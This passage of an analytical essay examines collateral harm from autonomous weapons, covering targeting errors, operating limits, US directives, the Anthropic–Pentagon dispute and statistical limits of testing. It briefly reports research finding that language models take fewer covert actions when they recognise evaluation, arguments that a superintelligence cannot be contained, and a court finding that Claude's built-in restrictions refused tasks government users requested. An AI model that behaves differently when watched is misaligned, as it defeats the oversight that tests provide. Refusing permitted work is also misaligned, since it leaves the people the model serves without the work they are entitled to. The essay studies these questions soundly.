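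The most important gap is in the first step. The Joint Chiefs of Staff report in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The later calculations cover only people near the target, so they don't account for the possibility that the target is a civilian.

The American strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 was a case of unforeseen collateral harm from human judgement. Drone crews followed a white Toyota through the city for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing an attack on the airport, where an Islamic State bomber had killed 13 US service members and many more Afghans three days earlier. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile hit the car it was aimed at and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military at first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake in September.

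The people who made this error were watching from a distance over many hours, and they read innocent movements as confirmation of what they already believed. Neither imprecision nor the terror of a soldier under fire caused it. Arkin hopes machines will avoid this kind of error, but it is less clear that they would have done so here, since a system trained on the same ideas about what a bomber's errands look like might well have flagged the same car.

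Reviews of strikes other than the one in Kabul suggest that official figures missed many civilian deaths. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq and reported in 2017 that about one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate that the American-led coalition acknowledged. In 2021, Khan and the *New York Times* published an investigation based on more than 1,300 of the military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties. The assessments included repeated cases of poor intelligence and mistaken identity, and none of those released recorded a finding of wrongdoing.

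*Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, written by former military personnel for Just Security, defends the American safeguards and argues that attention to failed operations distorts the public's sense of scale. This warning is fair for Kabul, which proves little about the average strike. It applies less to Khan and Gopal's work in northern Iraq, because they also counted strikes that killed no civilians, although their sample covered only certain places. Critics quoted by Defense Daily have asked the military to check whether its estimates are systematically too high or too low, which it could do by comparing them with what happened.

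The human record supports the second position in one respect. Unforeseen harm is normal in war, which counts against the claim that causing it makes machines unique. The ordinary American forecast of collateral harm leaves out passers-by, and trained analysts can watch a man for eight hours and mistake him for a bomber.

But these human failures are mostly foreseeable in kind. Years before the Kabul strike, the Joint Chiefs listed pedestrians, malfunctions and misidentified targets as things the estimate omits. A commander who reads the manual knows this and can watch the road for longer or wait until night. The first position is that some machine errors would be of a kind nobody has foreseen, and a long record of human errors does not refute that.

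An autonomous weapon also makes the forecast harder. The American procedure begins with an identified target and measures distances from it, but when an operator launches a loitering munition to find a truck on its own somewhere in a valley, there is not yet a target to measure from. The procedure's technique for moving targets offers a partial solution. Analysts draw circles around the houses along a vehicle's possible route instead of around the vehicle, and they treat anywhere inside those circles as too close to strike. An army could mark out a valley for an autonomous munition in the same way. That would protect people in the houses from a strike on a real military truck passing by, but it would not protect a family on the open road whose truck the munition mistakes for a military one.

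### The argument from speed

Supporters of autonomy also argue that people will soon be too slow to make these judgements. If an enemy's drones can find and attack a radar within seconds, a defender who waits half a minute for an officer's approval will lose the radar. Arkin's article quotes a prediction from 2002 that weapons would become "too fast, too small, too numerous" for people to direct. Supporters can add that an officer with two seconds to press a button is hardly exercising judgement, so removing him loses little.

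American doctrine has moved in this direction. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved new guidance on joint targeting, the procedure by which the US armed forces decide what to attack, and Bloomberg News reported its contents that June. The guidance says that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". According to the guidance, a person initiates actions in current systems, but in some future systems AI will initiate them while a person monitors.

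The doctrine also warns commanders against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and says the technology is expected to raise serious moral and legal dilemmas. The revision, which Bloomberg News reported after a strike had killed an estimated 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab, expands the guidance on protecting civilians. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions. This statement does not contradict the doctrine, because it describes present practice, while the doctrine describes a possible future. It also covers only AI, and an autonomous weapon can work without AI.

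Since then, the Pentagon has begun to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The mission quoted from the memo concerns cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange", and does not mention reducing civilian deaths. This suggests that armed forces will adopt these systems for military reasons whether or not the humanitarian argument holds.

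The need for speed may make autonomy necessary, but it does not show that autonomy is safe or that its errors resemble those of people. Speed can also help or harm civilians, depending on the task. The United States points out in its 2018 paper that automatic guns for shooting down incoming rockets give commanders more time to consider a response, so they need not fire back immediately into a town. A system that finds and attacks the rocket crews just as quickly would take that time away.

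A faster force may also attack more often. If autonomy halved the number of civilians killed per strike while the number of strikes tripled, total deaths would rise by half. Anyone who follows CNA's suggestion to judge outcomes must therefore decide whether to count deaths per strike or total deaths.

### Averages and rare disasters

If machines made fewer mistakes on average, that would be important, but it would not settle whether their risk is the same as that of human judgement, because two forces with similar average error rates can have very different worst cases.

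Suppose human forces kill 100 civilians by mistake every year in a long conflict. Autonomous weapons replace them and kill only 20 in an ordinary year, but each year there is a 1 percent chance of a failure that kills 5,000 more, perhaps because many weapons share a fault. The average is 20 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 70 deaths a year, which is still fewer than human forces caused. If the chance of the large failure is 2 percent, the average is 120, which is more than human forces caused.

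Experience would not easily show which is true, because the chance of ten years without the large failure is about 90 percent in the first case and 82 percent in the second. In either case, the army's machines would most likely have killed a fifth as many civilians over the decade as its soldiers used to, and the army would have learned almost nothing about whether it had made civilians safer.

People can also cause large disasters, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did, and a government can order a massacre without machines. The second position would be right about rare disasters too if human errors had the same spread as machine errors, but none of the evidence its supporters offer measures that spread. The survey of troops in Iraq covers everyday misconduct. The American working paper mostly describes what technologies "could" do, and even a more precise system may still attack the wrong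 target.

Arkin's condition that autonomous weapons stay out of war until they have demonstrated humanitarian benefits is more demanding than it appears. Although trials might show that a robot clearing rooms shoots fewer bystanders than soldiers do, they could not rule out a rare and much deadlier failure in a large force of such robots.

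## The case that the harm can be bounded by limits on use

Trials cannot rule out a rare and deadly failure, but that matters less if the weapon is used where it can do little damage. People who hold the third position accept that nobody can foresee everything an autonomous system will do. They argue that its users can still cap the harm in advance by restricting where they use it. A town does the same when it launches fireworks from a barge, because it cannot predict which rocket will misfire and a misfire over water rarely hurts anyone.

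The cap on harm comes from the operating envelope, the stated limits on where, when, against what types of target and under what conditions a system may act. An AI agent's envelope is mostly its permissions, such as which accounts it can open and how much money it can spend. If its company card has a $500 limit, the agent may make a bad purchase, but it cannot spend $5,000.

### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

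*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail the options for limiting autonomous weapons. The report was a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and drew on a workshop where experts worked through fictional but realistic missions on land, at sea and in the air.

An army can limit the weapon itself by restricting it to a narrow type of target, confining it to an area, switching it off after a set time, and giving it a small warhead or only a few munitions. It can also load a no-strike list of mapped schools and hospitals, and add a fail-safe that makes the weapon shut down, return or destroy itself if it strays or malfunctions. Boulanin and colleagues are particularly concerned about target profiles that also fit civilian vehicles, unless the army can reliably keep all such vehicles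 out of the area.

One limit on a system's surroundings is to keep civilians out of the area where it operates. A navy can declare an exclusion zone and turn civilian ships away from it, and soldiers can put up barriers and warning signs on land. Armed forces already use measures like these with sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and automatic air defences. Such measures are much harder to enforce in a town, where people have to go out for food and work.

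A person can also watch the weapon and stop it. This takes a working radio link, a clear picture of what is happening and enough time to react. The link adds a delay of milliseconds to minutes, and supervisors find it hard to stay alert for long periods.

Boulanin and colleagues want militaries to combine all these measures and to tighten some where others are weak. A ship under attack by many missiles has to fire too fast for a supervisor to check each shot, so its crew depends more on keeping civilian ships and aircraft away. If the enemy can jam the radio link, the military has to plan as though nobody will be able to intervene. Boulanin and colleagues think a weapon that attacks only objects might not need a supervisor in some narrow circumstances. They expect that a weapon used against people would always need someone to supervise it or control it directly, because a soldier can surrender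 at any moment.

### What the arithmetic shows

The user, on this view, must have "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects in the place where it will operate. Boulanin and colleagues do not ask for complete predictability, which they consider technically impossible. A rough calculation shows how far an envelope can go towards reasonable certainty:

*Expected wrong strikes = (civilian vehicles met per km² per hour) × (area in km²) × (hours) × (false-positive rate)*

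Suppose a drone with several small missiles hunts military trucks over farmland. It meets five civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour, and in trials it misclassified 0.1 percent of civilian vehicles as targets. If the commander lets it search 20 km² for two hours, the expected number of wrong strikes is 5 × 20 × 2 × 0.001 = 0.2, or an average of one per five missions. If it searches 2 km² for ten minutes, the expected number is about 0.0017, or one per 600 missions.

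| | 20 km² for 2 hours | 2 km² for 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles met | 200 | 1.7 |
| Wrong strikes at the tested rate (0.1%) | 0.2 | 0.0017 |
| Wrong strikes if the rate is ten times worse (1%) | 2 | 0.017 |
| Wrong strikes if it mistakes every vehicle (100%) | 200 | 1.7 |

In principle, the commander controls the area and the time exactly. The commander can reduce the density of traffic by picking a quiet road or waiting until night, but can only guess what it will be after launch. The commander has no control over the false-positive rate. Engineers estimated it in trials by showing the system known objects and counting its mistakes, and their estimate may be wrong for this valley.

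If the true rate is ten times worse than the tested one, expected wrong strikes rise tenfold in both columns. In the large envelope, the chance of at least one false match rises from about 18 percent to 87 percent, if the errors are independent. In the small one, it stays below 2 percent. The true rate would have to reach 12 percent, 120 times the tested rate, before the small envelope became as dangerous as the large one is at the tested rate.

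The bottom row is the best argument for the third position because it does not depend on the trials. Suppose some pattern on the road that no engineer had thought of made the drone mistake every vehicle for a target. The drone would meet fewer than two civilian vehicles on average in the small envelope. A drone that carries four missiles can also make at most four wrong strikes, even if its software fails in a way nobody foresaw.

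The calculation counts vehicles, although a bus may hold 50 people, and it ignores bystanders next to a truck that the drone was right to attack. Errors may also cluster. If the drone mistakes one refugee truck with a tarpaulin for a military one, it will probably make the same mistake with the next ten.

A small envelope also makes each mission less effective militarily. If enemy trucks are spread across the farmland in the same way as civilian ones, the drone will meet 120 times fewer of them too. An army that flew 120 short missions to make up for this would be back to 0.2 expected wrong strikes. Shrinking the envelope therefore reduces the harm per mission but not necessarily the harm per truck destroyed. To reduce the harm per truck, the commander has to choose the right 2 km², such as a forest track where a reconnaissance flight has just seen military trucks and no farmers.

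### Rating the risk

The formula treats a false-positive rate the same whether it comes from thousands of trials or a handful. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues try to correct for this in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Those colleagues include Taddeo, whose work on the predictability problem came up earlier.

A framework adapted from one that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses for climate risks divides the risk of a weapon into four parts. Hazard covers the weapon itself, including its warhead, range and ability to learn. Exposure covers the people and things within its reach. Vulnerability covers what makes them easy to harm. For example, some people cannot leave a battle zone because they are poor, disabled or forced to stay. Response covers the safeguards, such as geofences (electronic boundaries the weapon must not cross), time limits,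 remote off switches and outside audits.

Regulators would then place each weapon in a grid with five levels of harm, from minimal to major, and five bands of likelihood, each 20 percentage points wide. Each square has a risk rating of negligible, low, high or extreme. If the evidence for a likelihood is weak, regulators can treat the likelihood as higher.

The drone's 18 percent chance of a false match in the large envelope falls into the lowest band. If a false match would cause "serious" harm, the second-highest level, the grid rates the risk as negligible. If the trials were poor and regulators apply this correction, moving the drone up one band, the rating rises to high. That seems right, because the chance is 87 percent if the trials were wrong by a factor of ten.

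But the bands are too wide for rare disasters. A 1 percent chance of killing 5,000 people and a one-in-a-million chance of doing so would both count as low risks. Blanchard and colleagues present the grid as a starting point, acknowledge that others have criticised such grids, and mention continuous scales as an alternative.

Somebody must also decide how much risk is acceptable. Blanchard and colleagues suggest a ratio for this:

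*(interference with a legal principle × weight of that principle) ÷ (importance of the military interest × weight of that interest)*

A high ratio means that the principle, such as distinction, should take priority. The paper assigns no numbers to any principle, because there is no agreement on acceptable risk and any values could look arbitrary. It would leave the decision to a forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations, and it admits that it is hard to say who belongs to the "international community" whose tolerance counts. A commander could therefore use the method to see that one mission is riskier than another, but not yet to judge whether 0.2 wrong strikes is too many.

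### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued the United States' own rules on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised them in January 2023. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and reviewers check that a weapon's design allows this.

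The 2023 version also requires developers to test a weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. In effect, the rules also require an operating envelope, because a weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or prompt the operator for instructions.

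The directive does not set the size of that envelope. It does not require a person to approve each strike, and "appropriate" judgement could mean a careful decision before launch and none afterwards. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to complete it, required yearly reviews of the text, and called for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift from cautious governance to fast adoption.

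The deadline fell on 3 September. No public report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the update or what it would change. The Pentagon may have finished it without an announcement, since it had approved its new targeting doctrine that April without telling the public.

The update may also have to deal with definitions. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) points out that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. This matters because the senior review covers only the systems that officials put in that category.

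### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over whether a company could set its own limits on military use of its AI. The US military was using Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted the company to drop both exceptions.

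In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to run them. He thought such weapons needed guardrails that did not yet exist. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but it had not accepted.

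The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", which would leave the limits to the law and the military's own rules, including Directive 3000.09. Pentagon officials argued that a supplier should not have a say in military operations, and that a model with too many restrictions might shut down in the middle of one. This is a serious objection to bounding harm through limits, because they can also stop strikes that should go ahead. If a missile defence system wrongly holds its fire, the people it was protecting may die.

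In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the company challenged both decisions. The courts have split:

- On 27 August, a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and she blocked a wider government ban on the company.
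- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. They noted that built-in restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

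*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals and that the government no longer claimed the company could manipulate the model after deployment. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless Anthropic wins, contractors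 who use Claude in federal work face legal risk.

The lawsuits are about what the government may do to a supplier. They do not settle whether Claude can be trusted with a weapon, and Amodei's statement includes no error rates that would help settle it. The two sides were closer on autonomous weapons than their dispute suggests. Anthropic did not rule out such weapons for good, and the Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets on its own today. They disagreed mainly about who decides when that should change.

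### How the limits fail

An operating envelope protects people only if the weapon stays inside it. A geofence relies on accurate positioning, and an enemy who broadcasts false satellite signals can make the weapon calculate that it is still inside the fence when it has left. A fail-safe that depends on the same signals will not detect the error. A time limit is more reliable, because a clock or a small battery keeps working when navigation fails. A drone flying at 100 km/h can stray about 17 km under a ten-minute limit, but 200 km under a two-hour limit.

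Civilians can also enter the envelope. Suppose the commander picks the small area for ten minutes, expecting one or two civilian vehicles, and a column of 200 cars and trucks comes through from a village under attack. At the tested rate, the expected number of wrong strikes is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, the same as in the large envelope, so the convoy cancels the whole benefit of the tighter limits. Fighting makes such columns more likely, so traffic counts from a quiet week are a poor guide to how many vehicles will come. A short mission helps because less can change before it ends, and a supervisor with a camera might call the drone back. Warnings help less than they appear to, because people who cannot leave will still be there.

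Military need is harder to guard against because it leads the army itself to loosen the limits. American forces are under pressure to field autonomous systems quickly. In October 2026, the acting Secretary of the Army ordered faster fielding of "autonomous fires" and other robotic systems by the 2028 fiscal year, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The leaders of Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's effort to set up its Autonomous Warfare Command, wrote that month that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the military buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

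Judging systems by results is sensible, but the choice of results matters. If evaluators count mainly enemy trucks destroyed, a drone with loose limits on its use will look far better than the same drone with tight ones. They would also have to count civilian deaths against the drone, and many of those deaths are hard to see from the air.

Supervising many systems also takes many people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from research on military robots that calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. Ten drones with one payload each would need 10 + 10 + 1 = 21 people. An army that buys cheap drones by the thousand is unlikely to staff them at that rate, so it would have to rely more on limits of area and time.

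Those limits are also the easiest to relax. The drone that searched 2 km² for ten minutes can search 20 km² for two hours without any change to its hardware or software. A commander who is losing a battle only has to enter a larger area and a longer time.

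## How much testing can show about behaviour in use

Before a war, testing is the only way an army can find out how often a weapon mistakes civilian vehicles for targets. People who think this kind of harm is unforeseeable doubt that test-range results carry over to a battlefield.

### The rule of three

A weapon that makes no mistakes in its trials may still make them in use, and a simple rule shows how many. Count each civilian vehicle that the weapon sees as one trial, and let *p* be the chance that it attacks the vehicle. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a wrong attack is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, set that chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

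*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

*n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

*p ≈ 3/n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

To show with 95 percent confidence that a weapon wrongly attacks fewer than 1 in 10,000 civilian vehicles, testers have to present it with about 30,000 of them and see no mistakes. If it makes one mistake in n trials, the upper bound on its error rate rises to about 4.7/n, so they need roughly 47,000 trials in all. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports a similar target for the safety system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, of one failure per 10,000 demands. At 99 percent confidence, the same calculation gives about 46,000 tests without a failure.

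A short record without errors is weak evidence that a system is reliable. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on AI agents, criticises the idea of letting an agent act alone after ten approved actions without an error. Ten trials without an error cannot rule out a failure rate of 26 percent. Even an agent that fails only 0.5 percent of the time will make about five errors in 1,000 unattended actions.

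### Why a 99.9 percent accurate weapon can hit mostly civilians

The share of strikes that hit civilians depends on the weapon's error rate and on how many civilians it encounters. Suppose 10 military trucks drive among 10,000 civilian vehicles in a district, and a fleet of drones inspects them all. The drones correctly identify 95 percent of the military trucks and mistake 0.1 percent of the civilian vehicles for military ones. They strike 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 military trucks and 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 civilian vehicles. Just over half of the 19.5 strikes hit civilians, although the software classifies 99.9 percent of all vehicles correctly.

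| | Military depot | District | District, if the error rate is ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military trucks | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Strikes on military trucks | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Strikes on civilian vehicles | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| Share of strikes that hit civilians | 1% | 51% | 91% |

If the army wants 95 percent of its strikes in the district to hit military trucks, it can strike no more than 1 in 20,000 civilian vehicles. Testers would need 60,000 trials without a wrong strike to show that the system meets this limit.

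Tests on a range can easily miss this problem, even when the drones do very well. If they find 95 of 100 military trucks and leave all 100 civilian ones alone, the result rules out only false-positive rates above about 3 percent. At 3 percent, the drones would hit 300 civilian vehicles in the district.

### What the rule assumes

The rule of three holds only under several conditions, and war makes each of them harder to meet.

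The trials have to be independent. If testers film 300 trucks a hundred times each, they get 30,000 trials, but a drone that misjudges a truck once will probably misjudge it again. In the worst case, they have learned about only 300 trucks, and the bound is 1 percent instead of 0.01 percent. Errors also cluster in war, as with the refugee trucks under tarpaulins. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows how to calculate the confidence that remains when testers suspect their results depend on one another.

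The system in the trials also has to be the one the army uses. The frequent retraining that Wood and Rebera described breaks this condition, because a retrained network is a new system with no clean trials. An army that tests 1,000 vehicles a day would need a month to rebuild the record after each update. Few commanders would wait that long in the middle of a war, with the enemy changing its tactics.

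A failure is counted only if somebody notices it. Staff on a test range know which trucks are military because they put them there, but after a real strike, people may never find out who was in the truck. Combat experience therefore does not reliably correct a mistaken estimate of the failure rate from trials.

Developers can also tune a system to pass, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) points out. A drone that hardly ever reports a target will pass any test that counts only wrong attacks, so testers have to count missed targets as well. Competition between suppliers also makes it more likely that a bad weapon will pass. A weapon that wrongly attacks 1 in 10,000 vehicles has a 5 percent chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a mistake. If 20 companies enter weapons with that same error rate, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of them will make no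 mistakes.

Some language models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that models took fewer covert actions, such as withholding information from the user, when they were aware of being evaluated. A clean test record may therefore show only how a model behaves when it detects a test. This is mainly a problem for AI agents, because the image classifier in a munition cannot recognise a test.

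### New conditions and deliberate deception

The hardest condition to meet is that the trials represent the circumstances of use. Benjamin Recht and colleagues showed in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) that even small differences can matter. They collected new photographs for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition, and followed the original procedure as closely as they could. The networks they tested were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs. Newer networks do better, but the researchers were trying to keep everything the same, whereas a weapon that moves to a new front may meet different vehicles, weather and roads all at once. In the district example, a tenfold rise in the false-positive rate would increase the share of strikes that hit civilians from 51 to 91 percent.

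Testing in more places helps against changes in conditions that nobody intends. If a drone does equally well in ten kinds of terrain, there is less reason to worry that it will do worse in an eleventh.

Testing helps much less against an enemy who is looking for cases the system handles badly. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a trial in which eight US marines tried to approach a detection system undetected. Engineers had trained it on marines walking around. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system did not detect any of the eight.

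The marines were trying to avoid detection, but an enemy can also make civilian vehicles look like targets, either to waste the weapon's missiles or to discredit its owner. The rule of three cannot account for this because it assumes that vehicles in the war are drawn at random from the same population as those in the trials. If a weapon fails on only one kind of vehicle in 10,000, an enemy who discovers which kind can build a thousand of them.

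### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some people argue on mathematical grounds that no analysis of an AI system could ever be enough. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others don't. "Never harms a person" is such a property. Blanchard and colleagues cite Rice's work when discussing the unpredictability of autonomous weapons.

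The underlying idea comes from Alan Turing, who had shown that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply this to harm:

1. Take any program, and call it T. Write a second program that runs T in isolation and then, if T ever stops, harms someone.
2. The second program does harm exactly when T stops.
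3. A perfect harm checker would therefore reveal whether T stops.
4. Since T could be any program, the checker would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. So there is no perfect harm checker.

Some researchers conclude that people could not contain a superintelligent AI by working out in advance which of its actions would do harm. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can certify a general AI as safe for every possible input.

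But the theorem only rules out a single procedure that is right about every program. It does not make any particular program unpredictable. For example, anyone who can read a program that prints "hello" and stops can tell that it is harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that engineers verify restricted programs, for instance in train scheduling, although they think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless.

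*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains that a typical image-recognition network always finishes after a fixed amount of computation and accepts inputs of a fixed size. In principle, engineers could therefore try every input and check every output. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, but the number of possible images makes it impractical. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 80,000 bits, so the number of possible images has about 24,000 digits. The theorem becomes relevant again if developers run a model in a loop and let its output determine when the loop stops, as they often do with agents, but a cap on the number of steps removes this problem.

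In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) generated 2.2 million random programs and found that about 1.6 percent of those he could classify performed a forbidden action. When he ran each program for only eight steps, he missed up to 30 percent of the bad ones, depending on program length. With 128 steps, he missed none. However, when he wrote programs to defeat a checker, they defeated every checker that did not run them for practically the whole time limit. He describes the obstacle as "adversarial, not typical". Tests on a range can likewise miss failures that an enemy would deliberately provoke in war.

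Engineers can therefore analyse a munition that has fixed software and must finish within ten minutes. Blanchard and colleagues add that a system's hardware and software limit what it can do, even if its behaviour within those limits is unpredictable. Engineers could also prove that a network never reports a truck when the picture is completely black. But they have no definition against which to check whether it recognises refugees, because nobody can specify in terms of pixels which pictures show them.

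### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best evidence that people can measure the safety of an AI system that acts on its own in public, though early calculations were discouraging. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, worked out how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

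Companies put the cars on the road anyway, one city at a time, and most of the evidence has come from their use there. Waymo has the largest record. It opened its robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

Waymo's own researchers wrote the most recent peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, the main results were 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers would have had.

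*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study released as a preprint in July 2026, also found a large reduction in crashes. The three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. They read companies' crash reports one by one and kept those that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million in the same cities, excluding motorways. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco, and there was none in Austin, where the sample was small.

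This is strong evidence about crashes in general but not about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles, while human drivers would have had about one. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 fatal crashes over that distance, nearly three times the human rate, so the clean record is almost no evidence that Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Waymo's total had passed 220 million miles by March 2026 and was growing by more than 4 million a week, according to the news site EVwire. At that pace, it would have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million in July, but nearly all of those miles came after the cars had entered public service.

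The comparisons have other weaknesses. Many driverless cars have nobody in them when they crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that this accounts for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in how often crashes injure someone. Empty cars do not explain why there are fewer crashes, however. The crash figures also leave out dangers such as passing school buses and blocking emergency vehicles, as Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) complains.

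We can also infer little about other companies' cars from Waymo's success. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track in Michigan. It showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver. They also found previously unknown dangerous situations. These results support testing, because it exposed the failures before anyone used the system on a large scale.

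### Could a weapon build up the same kind of record?

Waymo's cars drive themselves only in places and conditions the company has chosen. An army can also restrict a weapon to a surveyed area, but fighting changes the area by destroying bridges and driving people from their homes. Waymo's cars have coped with new places so far. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gives company figures for Atlanta, one of Waymo's newer cities, where the cars had 86 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles. But these figures don't show how a system would perform against an enemy trying to make it cause harm, because hardly anyone in Atlanta was trying to do that.

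Some systems operate without an enemy, which is the one advantage a weapon cannot have. An army should pay a team to attack its weapon before release, but the real enemy will have longer to study it and more reason to succeed.

Systems can be released gradually, at least in peacetime. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this can work for airliners. Flight tests might consist of about 1,000 flights, far too few to establish the safety of the tens of millions of flights that a successful model will make. But at first regulators need enough confidence only for a few aircraft over perhaps six months, and each safe period then gives them evidence for allowing a larger fleet in the next.

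A weapon would build a record more slowly, because armies rarely fire in peacetime and a loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes. An army could speed this up by running the targeting software on unarmed surveillance drones and recording what it would have attacked. Tens of thousands of civilian vehicles could pass under the cameras without danger to anyone, allowing the army to measure the false-positive rate in realistic traffic. Once a war begins, however, there may be strong pressure to release thousands of weapons before the record is long enough.

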